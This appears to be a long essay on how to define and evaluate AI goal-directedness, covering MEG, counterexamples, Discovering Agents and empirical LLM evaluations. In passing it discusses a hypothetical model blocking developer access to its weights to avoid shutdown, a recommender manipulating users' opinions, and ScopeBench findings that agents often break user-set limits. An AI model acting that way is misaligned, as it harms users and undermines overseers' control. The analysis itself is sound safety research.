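The first row also shows a limitation of the search. If the true reward is among the candidate utility functions, the best score over all candidates is at least the true reward's score. The neural network averaged 34.3, below the known reward's 37.8, so it apparently missed better candidates. The paper acknowledges that this algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the best score.

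### Limits of the measure

MEG depends heavily on which variables an investigator chooses. Any policy that always makes a definite choice has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. Investigators can leave actions out of the target variables, but other variables may contain the same information. For example, the mouse that always turns right scores zero for cheese but 0.69 for ending up on the right.

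Leaving out an important variable causes the opposite problem. A system may be strongly directed towards something nobody measured and score close to zero for everything else. Dividing a variable into finer categories can also change the result. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

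The score also applies only to the circumstances in which the investigator measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first action may end up in different parts of the environment, where their scores can differ by any amount. Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs get the same score under the ordinary rules because they make the same moves. MEG could distinguish them if someone reversed the rules and measured again. The paper suggests extending MEG to such interventions, which are central to an earlier causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues. Without that extension, a high score in training isn't enough to support an argument about risk in new situations.

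According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer could in principle identify a system's goal from behaviour alone if the observer could see everything relevant and design new environments, and if the system maximised its utility perfectly and generalised perfectly to those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. MEG doesn't require perfect maximisation, but logs of past behaviour aren't enough for it, because an investigator needs access to the environment to run different policies and record the results.

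Even with that access, the calculation may take too much computing power. In CliffWorld the algorithm had to work out the value of actions in only 40 squares, and the researchers ran it on a laptop. They warn that it may be intractable in environments with many more dimensions, and they left larger experiments with real-world data to future work.

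## What a counterexample shows against a designed definition

Zoologists knowingly excluded whales from *piscis*, so nobody could refute their definition by pointing to a whale. But a designed definition can still fail, and people often discover the failure by thinking about a particular case. A critic who describes a case where a measure such as MEG seems to give the wrong result may have found a fatal defect, a minor one or none, and can't tell which from how wrong the result feels.

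### Too narrow or too wide

In a passage that Brun quotes, Carnap called it "a much less serious objection" to say that an explicatum is too narrow than to say that it is too wide.

This ranking makes sense for someone who wants general laws. If every G has the property P, that law stays true when we remove things from G, but it may become false when we add some. For example, the law that every *piscis* has gills would still be true if a zoologist accidentally left eels out of *piscis*, but not if they included whales.

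Someone building a detector of dangerous systems relies on a claim that runs the other way, that every dangerous system is G. Removing things from G can make that claim false, and adding things can't. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 systems, of which 10 are dangerous. A narrow definition flags 7 of the dangerous systems and no safe ones, while a wide definition flags all 10 along with 90 safe ones. If missing a dangerous system costs *L* and investigating a false alarm costs *c*, the wide definition is better when

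$$3L > 90c, \quad \text{or} \quad L > 30c.$$

If a missed system could cause a catastrophe and a false alarm takes up a week of an engineer's time, the developer should choose the wide definition. But a definition that flagged all 1,000 systems would be too wide, because it wouldn't distinguish between them.

Carnap didn't apply his own ranking everywhere. Brun points out that Carnap also accepted explicata wider than the old concept, such as a concept of velocity that applies to things at rest. Brun concludes that there is no general rule and that people have to decide case by case.

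### When a theory should overrule a verdict

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that even philosophers who only want to know what a word already means shouldn't treat every clash with intuition as a refutation. The main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers gave up because of cases like Smith and the ten coins. By contrast, utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that maximises utility, sometimes seems to require punishing an innocent person, and ethicists count that against the theory but rarely think it settles the matter.

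Intuitions are often wrong. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judged that two things were more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Intuitions are also hard to check. Galileo could test his telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then going to look at them, but we have no similar test for intuitions about knowledge. Moti Mizrahi points out that, logically, a counterexample shows only that either the theory or some further assumption is false. One such assumption is that intuitive judgements about imagined cases are a good guide to the subject.

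Weatherson judges a theory by how well it agrees with intuitions, whether its theoretical consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out something theoretically important, and how simple it is. Counterexamples bear on the first criterion, so a theory that does well on the others can survive some of them. A counterexample also counts for less when the intuition behind it is weak, and many philosophers give less weight to fantastic cases than to ordinary ones.

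A counterexample counts even less against a definition if we can explain why the intuition behind it is mistaken. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call it either. Paul Grice thought it sounds odd because people usually mention that an action was voluntary only when they have a reason to, such as a suspicion that it was wrong. So scratching one's head can be voluntary even though nobody would normally say so.

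*Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* makes a related argument by treating verdicts about cases as noisy data. A scientist who draws a curve through every data point reproduces the measurement errors, so a simpler curve that misses a few points is sometimes better.

This tolerance has limits. The theory that anyone who exists knows every truth is very simple, but it conflicts with almost everything people believe about knowledge. Weatherson accepts that such a theory is false for that reason.

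To defend the old theory of knowledge, Weatherson also needs a controversial account of meaning, on which a word refers to the property that best combines fit with people's usage, simplicity and importance. Someone who designs a definition of agency doesn't need this account, because they don't claim that "agent" already has the meaning they propose. They still have to show that their concept is important enough to justify overturning the verdicts that conflict with it.

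The paper ends with a better way to use Gettier's cases, one that Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson. Some justified true beliefs are justified, in some sense, because they are true. In others, like Smith's, the justification and the truth coincide by luck. The cases may therefore show that "justified true belief" groups together two kinds of belief that have little to do with each other. That would give even someone who doesn't trust intuitions about Smith a reason to reject the theory. Weatherson finds the argument plausible, but thinks that few of the later counterexamples to theories of knowledge could support a similar one.

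Shah's tic-tac-toe table supports an argument like Klein's. A definition based on behaviour under the ordinary rules groups the table with the program that computes its moves, although the two behave very differently once the rules change. That difference is a reason to separate them, even for someone with no intuition about which one is trying to win.

### Lakatos's polyhedra

In mathematics, a counterexample can show exactly what is wrong with a concept. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces always satisfy

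$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Anyone can check this by counting, without relying on intuition.

The class could give up the conjecture, which Lakatos calls surrender. It could also redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count, which he calls monster-barring. Exception-barring keeps the definition but adds exceptions to the conjecture, or limits the conjecture to a safer class such as solids without dents or holes. Monster-adjustment reinterprets the counterexample. For example, one spiky solid has 12 faces shaped like five-pointed stars, and the formula gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Someone who instead counts its 60 visible triangles as the faces gets 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

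Lakatos preferred to look for the step at which the proof fails. The proof in his dialogue treats the polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. That is impossible with the hollow cube, whose surface is in two separate pieces. As Currie explains, if a counterexample refutes a theorem without contradicting any premise stated in the proof, the proof must depend on a hidden premise. The mathematician states it and adds it to the theorem as a condition. If P means "is a polyhedron", Q means "satisfies the formula" and P′ combines the premises of the proof, the theorem changes from

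$$\forall x\,(Px \rightarrow Qx) \quad \text{to} \quad \forall x\,(P'x \rightarrow Qx).$$

It may take several counterexamples to find every premise. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of one face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, even though its surface can be stretched flat. A later step of the proof fails for this solid because one of its faces is a ring, so the theorem needs another condition.

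Conditions found in this way can lead to new concepts. Lakatos, quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), describes mathematicians checking whether such a concept appears in other proofs, and eventually turning the old counterexamples into examples in a new field. Topologists now use V − E + F to classify surfaces, so a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which it equals 0, no longer looks like a monster. According to the post, this pattern probably doesn't fit every case in which mathematicians develop a concept.

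Adding a clause to a definition of agency just to exclude rocks is what Lakatos called monster-barring. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about means and ends is closer to what he recommended. The recommender whose target opinion varies with circumstances would be a counterexample to a simpler version of the theorem, but the theorem's condition excludes it. The proof needs this condition, which nobody would have thought of by consulting their intuitions about goals.

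The hollow cube refutes a general statement about polyhedra, whereas Gettier's case, as philosophers usually use it, shows only that a classification seems wrong. A designed definition is much more vulnerable to the first kind of objection, because people adopt it for the general statements, measurements and decisions it supports.

### Four questions about a counterexample

These arguments suggest a procedure for dealing with a case that someone raises against a designed definition:

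1. Does the definition really give the verdict that the critic attributes to it?
2. Does the case fall within the definition's intended use?
3. Does the verdict make a theorem false, a measurement misleading or a safety inference unreliable?
4. What would it cost to repair the definition?

| What the answers show | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The definition doesn't give that verdict | Dismiss the case | A critic who says that *piscis* includes seals |
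| The case is outside the intended use | Restrict the domain | The botanist's "berry" in a kitchen |
| The verdict is odd but nothing depends on it | Accept the verdict | Whales are not *piscis* |
| Something fails and a repair is worth its cost | Revise the definition | Conditions on polyhedra |
| Different uses need different verdicts | Split the concept | The two senses of "confirms" |

If something important fails and every repair costs too much, people should abandon the definition.

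The question about intended use is the easiest to abuse, because someone could defend any definition by declaring each awkward case irrelevant. Brun's advice to write down the purpose before proposing an explicatum helps prevent this. Even a restriction made in good faith limits how a definition can be used. For example, if a definition of agency isn't meant to cover language models, nobody can use it in an argument about them.

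### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard describe three awkward cases for MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. All three modify the example of the mouse in the grid:

- There is no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse pursuing cheese looks no different from one wandering at random.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so there is again no difference between random and optimal behaviour.
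- A black hole takes the cheese's place. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

They conclude from the case without cheese that the definition is too permissive, because it counts any system as goal-directed towards anything the system cannot influence. They present the stone mainly as a step towards the black hole, and allow that MEG may already handle the stone.

The objection has some force against the informal idea behind MEG. When every action is optimal, whatever the mouse does is consistent with the hypothesis that it is pursuing the goal. But such a hypothesis doesn't predict anything well, and the formula accounts for this.

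Without cheese, every policy has an expected utility of −1. The most random policy at that level chooses left and right with equal probability, so it is the only policy that MEG can use as a prediction. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log \tfrac{1}{2} - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

This is true even of a mouse that always turns left. Every policy reaches the black hole and has an expected utility of +1, so the same calculation gives 0. The stone has only one available action, so its score is log 1 − log 1, which is also 0.

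MacDermott and colleagues show that a system scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether this result covers the black hole. The doubt is reasonable, because the result is stated only for diagrams with no path from the decision to the utility, and one could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its final position. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. That is still true with the arrow, so the score is still 0.

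They also reply that all behaviours in the grid without cheese are equally goal-directed, since 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get there. That is correct, but the behaviours are equal because none of them provides any evidence of a goal. A highest score of 0 would be a problem if MEG divided each score by the highest attainable one, since 0/0 is undefined, but MEG doesn't do this.

So the answer to the first question is no in all three cases, and none of them is a sound objection to the formula. They still show how it can be misapplied. Suppose an observer lists left, right and staying still as the stone's options, as if it could take any of them. The stone always stays still, so it always misses the cheese. Two of the three options miss it, and the most random policy that always misses gives each of those a probability of 1/2. The score is log(1/2) − log(1/3), or about 0.41,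 and the signed version is −0.41, as if the stone were avoiding cheese.

The error is in the model of the stone, which includes moves the stone can't make, but nothing in the formula prevents this. People who use MEG need a rule to list only actions available to the system. The rule is easy to apply to a stone but harder to apply to a language model that never gives certain instructions, because it may be unclear whether the language model is unable to give them or has learned not to.

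The grid without cheese also shows that a mouse with no interest in cheese and a hungry mouse with none to find both score zero. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the zero that a mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues already warn against this inference, so the right response is to accept the score and test the mouse again where there is cheese.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

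Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want cheese now or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. In general, they ask how anyone can distinguish a goal described by *n* conditions from one described by the same conditions and one more.

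MEG does give the verdict its critics object to. If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, a mouse that always finds it scores 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting cheddar. The case is also within MEG's intended use, since investigators want the measure to help them identify the goals of trained systems.

The difference sometimes affects what we should predict. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that blocks "sudo" (administrator) access to its weights. The model might be trying to keep out intruders, or everyone, including its developers. If only intruders have tried to get in so far, both goals would have led to the same behaviour, but they would lead to very different behaviour when a developer tries to shut the model down. They also ask whether the mouse would be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal ownership of the cheese, but few predictions depend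 on the answers.

More tests can solve part of the problem. If cheddar and brie are placed at random on opposite sides of the grid and the mouse always goes to the cheddar, wanting cheddar still scores 0.69, but wanting any cheese now scores 0, because both moves lead to cheese. Each test can distinguish only goals that would lead to different behavior in that test. If a goal may or may not include each of ten details, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, although ten well-chosen tests might be enough to tell them apart. A more serious problem is that investigators can't test for details they haven't thought of, so they should limit their conclusions by saying which alternatives their tests ruled out.

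Another of their cases adds a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does. If the second mouse's policy is fixed and known, we can treat it as part of the environment and calculate MEG as before. If each mouse is trying to anticipate the other, calculating MEG becomes a game theory problem, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could restrict MEG to systems that act alone, but it would then not cover the AI agents that developers deploy in large teams.

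### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard rely partly on Dennett to conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They argue that if several descriptions of a system's goals predict its behaviour equally well, a measurement can't show that the system really has the goals in one description rather than another.

They also tested whether a system's goal can be detected from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that systems can encode the same goal in so many ways that the weights don't reveal it. But they acknowledge that the failure may come from the classifiers they used, and the experiment covered only two artificial tasks. The result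 is weak evidence about other methods, such as examining a network's activity while it works.

Their conclusion is right if "objectively" means without choosing any model, because MEG can't be calculated until someone has specified the variables, the available actions and the environment. But many ordinary measurements also depend on such a choice. A passenger walking forward on a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, two investigators who make the same choices and calculate correctly will get the same score for a known utility function, whatever they hoped to find. MEG also doesn't require a system to have exactly one goal, since wanting cheese and wanting cheddar can both score 0.69.

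The comparison with speed reveals a weakness in MEG. Physicists can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the ground, but MEG has no general way to convert a score for one set of variables into a score for another. The theorem about means and ends gives only an inequality between two such scores, and only under a special condition. Two laboratories that choose different variables may therefore be unable to compare their results.

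Rajcic and Søgaard are more moderate towards the end of the paper. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, but ask researchers to make their assumptions explicit and to use the measures only in suitable settings. That is good advice and compatible with using MEG. They would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents, though they concede that people may later use AI systems in ways the simulations didn't anticipate. This approach also depends on a model, because anyone running such a simulation has to choose what to put in it and what to record.

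### Avoiding cheese and maximising anything

MEG gives a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese the same score as one that finds it equally reliably. This result is odd, but MacDermott and colleagues accept it because the two mice provide equally strong evidence that their behavior is not accidental.

Someone with a different purpose may have to respond differently. Suppose a developer measures whether a tutoring program is directed at students' exam marks and gets a high score. The program could be reliably raising or lowering the marks, and a developer who took the score as good news might release a harmful product. A signed score would prevent this mistake with little extra effort. It makes sense here to split the concept and keep both measures, an unsigned one for the strength of the evidence and a signed one for the direction.

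No such response can save the definition of an agent as anything that maximises some utility function. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, set out exactly why everything meets it. Take a policy π that always chooses a definite action, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far. Define the utility of taking action *a* after *h* as

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

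Over 100 steps, π gets a total utility of 100, the most any policy can get. A policy that chooses at random also maximises a utility function, since every policy maximises one that gives all outcomes the same value. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that twitches. However pointless the twitching looks, some utility function ranks it above everything else the creature could do.

The definition clearly implies that everything is G, and restricting it to a particular kind of system wouldn't help, because the construction works for every kind. This also makes the definition useless. Any law that is true of every G is also true of teapots, so it can't describe anything special about agents. Measurement is pointless too, because no observation could make it more or less likely that a system is G. *Piscis* was useful even though it misclassified whales, because it still separated one group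 of animals from the rest, but this definition puts every system in the same group.

A repair has to rule out some utility functions, and each way of doing so has a drawback. One way is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state a system reaches. This excludes Omohundro's driver, because no assignment of numbers to the three cities can represent circular preferences. But it also excludes someone who cares how they reach a result, for instance whether they keep a promise. Another way is to penalise complicated utility functions, which requires a measure of complexity. MacDermott and colleagues mention that option but instead let investigators leave out a system's actions, which makes the result depend on the variables the investigators choose.

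The counterexample defeats the definition, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is safe. In the discussion under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah agreed that if very intelligent AI systems had goals, slightly wrong goals would be dangerous. Some defenders of the risk argument reply that developers reward systems for achieving outcomes, so training will eliminate a system that only twitches or drives in circles. That may well be true, but they have to support it with evidence about how training works.

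## How to tell whether a definition is fruitful for safety work

Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by the laws or theorems that people can state with it. Safety researchers want theorems too, but they also have to measure trained systems, predict their behavior and decide how to build the next ones. For their purposes, Carnap's criterion becomes five checks.

| Check | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
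| General theorems | People can prove something substantial about every system that meets the definition | The only results restate the definition or are true of everything |
| Measurement on real systems | Two teams can apply it to the same trained model and get the same answer | It works only in toy examples or needs information that nobody has |
| Prediction in new conditions | Knowing that a system meets it improves forecasts of what the system does when circumstances change | It fits past behaviour, but forecasts based on it are no better than guesses |
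| Guidance for design | Developers change a design or withdraw a safety claim because of it | Developers would have made the same choices without it |
| Use by other people | Researchers outside the original team get results with it | Others borrow the word and change its meaning |

A definition may do well on one check and badly on another, and its purpose determines which checks matter most. For example, a regulator doesn't need theorems, but an argument about systems nobody has built yet depends mainly on prediction in new conditions.

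### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

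Kenton and colleagues call systems like the rock accidentally optimal. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a formal definition based on how much an objective helps to compress a description of a system's behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for a system that makes only one choice, between two options, because a description of that behaviour is already too short to compress.

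The test for adaptation involves a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

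and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter then lowers *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. Lowering *p* to 0.25 instead would have the same effect.

Another intervention can distinguish ends from means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, so it might care where it ends up. To test this, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The behaviour that MEG scores doesn't show this difference, which is why MacDermott and colleagues called some intermediate goals pseudo-terminal.

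Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent. One demanding assumption is that every agent chooses the best policy available after any intervention. The procedure also makes mistakes when another assumption fails. For example, it counts a robot and the person it assists as one agent if they have exactly the same goal.

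Whether something counts as an agent under this definition sometimes depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the process that trained it is. This makes the definition awkward to apply for an investigator who has only the finished policy, though less so if the system can use information about a change without further training, as Shah's tic-tac-toe program does when it reads the reversed rules.

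### A safety claim that didn't hold up

The definition has already affected a judgement about design. In 2021 Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed a safer version of their click-maximising recommender because the original could benefit from changing its users' opinions. Developers would reward the new version for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions, not for actual clicks. In their diagram, no arrow runs from the users' changed opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the new version would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

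Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if recommended posts began to affect people differently. Developers often train user models on past clicks, so the new reactions would show up in the click data, then in the model's predictions, and finally in the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to how its posts influence people, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way. Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably assumed a user model built some other way, and their conclusion may hold for that design. But the same diagram describes both designs, so a developer has to check how the user model was built before calling the system safe.

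The definition does worse on measurement. *Discovering Agents* works through its examples on diagrams, and its procedure needs experiments that may be impractical on a large system. The simplest version tests each pair of variables under every combination of settings of the others. With ten yes-or-no variables, that means 2⁸ = 256 combinations for each pair. The full procedure also adds a variable for each of the ten to describe how that variable responds to its causes. Faster methods exist, but they usually require more assumptions.

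In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their concept of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition. To have functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They argue that groups of fairly simple agents can have abilities that none of their members has.

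Each condition comes in degrees. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp after dropping things adapts more deeply than a language model that only responds to its context, and a person who abandons a whole strategy adapts more deeply still. A thermostat doesn't adapt at all, so it lacks functional agency.

This only partly passes the fifth check. The requirement to represent outcomes concerns a system's internal workings, which the intervention test doesn't examine. Miehling and colleagues found Kenton and colleagues' idea useful, but they didn't use the test that makes it exact. They rated their examples from general descriptions, without intervening on any of them.

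### Unable or unwilling?

A student who can't write a good essay and one who can't be bothered may hand in equally bad work. Measures of goal-directedness based on performance have the same problem, because a system may miss its goal through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

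$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here 𝔼[R] is average performance, π is the model's actual policy, π₀ acts at random, and π_c* is the best policy for something with the model's capabilities. Suppose the task is to build a high tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

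Rajcic and Søgaard suggest in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. In both cases, though, the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula gives 0/0. Anyone using the score has to leave out tasks where ability makes no difference.

To estimate π_c*, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. They used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height, so averaging four measurements would halve the error. There were four main tasks:

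- build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them
- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible
- do the same and also build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that each action is replaced by a random one and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia
- build two equal towers without being told the heights

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each setting to work out how well each model would have done if it had performed every part as well as it did in isolation.

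No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the typical error of about 1 cm.

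The goal-directedness score also differed from performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers in isolation but did no better than the other models when it had to plan and build, so it scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

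Everitt and colleagues tested whether the poor results came from long conversations rather than a lack of effort. They led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better this way, so length can't be the full explanation. The method still assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. It also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a model that developers have trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

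This definition does well on measurement, but its record on prediction is promising but limited. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in mostly the same order on how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. However, all of these tests involve stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues thought that establishing the measure's predictive power would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

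### Measurements from 2026

Later studies have tested newer models on other kinds of task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids where it had to reach a goal square. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model pursues the goal and hasn't just learned particular layouts.

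Other changes revealed behaviour that the goal didn't explain. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed that reaching the goal square was the model's only goal would have predicted these runs badly. The researchers think the model may have learned in training that keys matter in games.

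They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstructions were themselves inaccurate. Overall, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on them, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grids, so some of the apparent explanations may be coincidences. Simple attempts to alter the representation also didn't reliably change the model's moves.

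*ScopeBench* (2026) separates ability from another kind of willingness, which is whether an agent stays within its user's limits when breaking them would help it succeed. The researchers ran 30 tasks with and without such limits. Across models, success rates ranged from 12.2 to 81.1 per cent, and models broke the limits in an estimated 13.3 to 65.6 per cent of runs. The two measures diverged, so a developer can't infer from a model's ability whether it will respect the limits. Automatic checks alone found violations in at most 32.2 per cent of runs for any model, and a second judge that read the full record found 331 more.

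A utility function may also fail to predict behaviour outside the setting where researchers measured it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model did the same task twice, such as writing an essay or translating a text, with prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. One prompt might promise to save a certain number of people of one nationality, while the other promised to save people of another. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcomes then compared the results. If a model's measured preferences acted as incentives, it would do better work for the outcome it preferred. The researchers report a gap between preferences and behaviour, so such a utility function fails the third check if it is meant to predict effort.

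### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

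The proof needs a particular definition of an agent. It is a policy that receives a goal as well as the history so far. For every goal ψ with up to *n* steps, it must succeed almost as often as the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{success on } \psi \mid \pi) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success on } \psi \mid \pi').$$

The number δ is the failure rate the definition allows, relative to the best policy. The goals include sequences of steps and choices between two sequences. The definition requires only competence, so the agent doesn't need to have consistent preferences or maximise a utility function.

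The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to find this out from the agent's policy alone. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by pressing the button ten times and getting at most *r* openings, or by doing so and getting more than *r*. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent pursues that. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so it switches. The switch at 7 shows that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If *P* is the true probability, the error is at most

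$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such bound holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can perform perfectly even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

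They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the definition, yet the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This matters because real systems are unlikely to meet the definition exactly. The original proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, covers cases where it can't.

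The result does very well on the first check and offers some guidance for design. Training a general agent without an explicit world model doesn't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, because the agent will have to learn a model anyway. Investigators might be able to extract that model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

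The definition also excludes some things people call agents. A chess engine pursues one goal, so it isn't an agent in this sense, and neither is the mouse that always finds the cheese, although it gets the highest possible MEG score. The definition would also exclude a system that ignored its instructions and pursued a fixed goal of its own, which is one of the main kinds of system that people worried about AI risk have in mind. Anyone who cites the theorem in a risk argument has to show that the system in question can achieve many different goals on request.

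A result may mean little when its concepts are loose. An older example is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller responds to each state in a fixed way. The theorem is often taken to show that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify, and few people would say that such a controller contains a model. Researchers still use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they apply "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

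### Judging fruitfulness in advance

Carnap could tell that *piscis* was fruitful because zoologists had already discovered what its members had in common. But someone choosing a definition of agency today can't know how many theorems people will prove with it over the next ten years. Past successes are also a misleading guide, because people remember successful concepts like temperature far better than the quantities that psychologists defined and then dropped.

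The number of results a definition produces also depends on how much work people put into it. Tom Everitt, for example, co-wrote the papers on MEG, *Discovering Agents*, the block-stacking tests and the world-model theorem. A better definition might have produced far fewer results by now if only one person had worked on it part-time.

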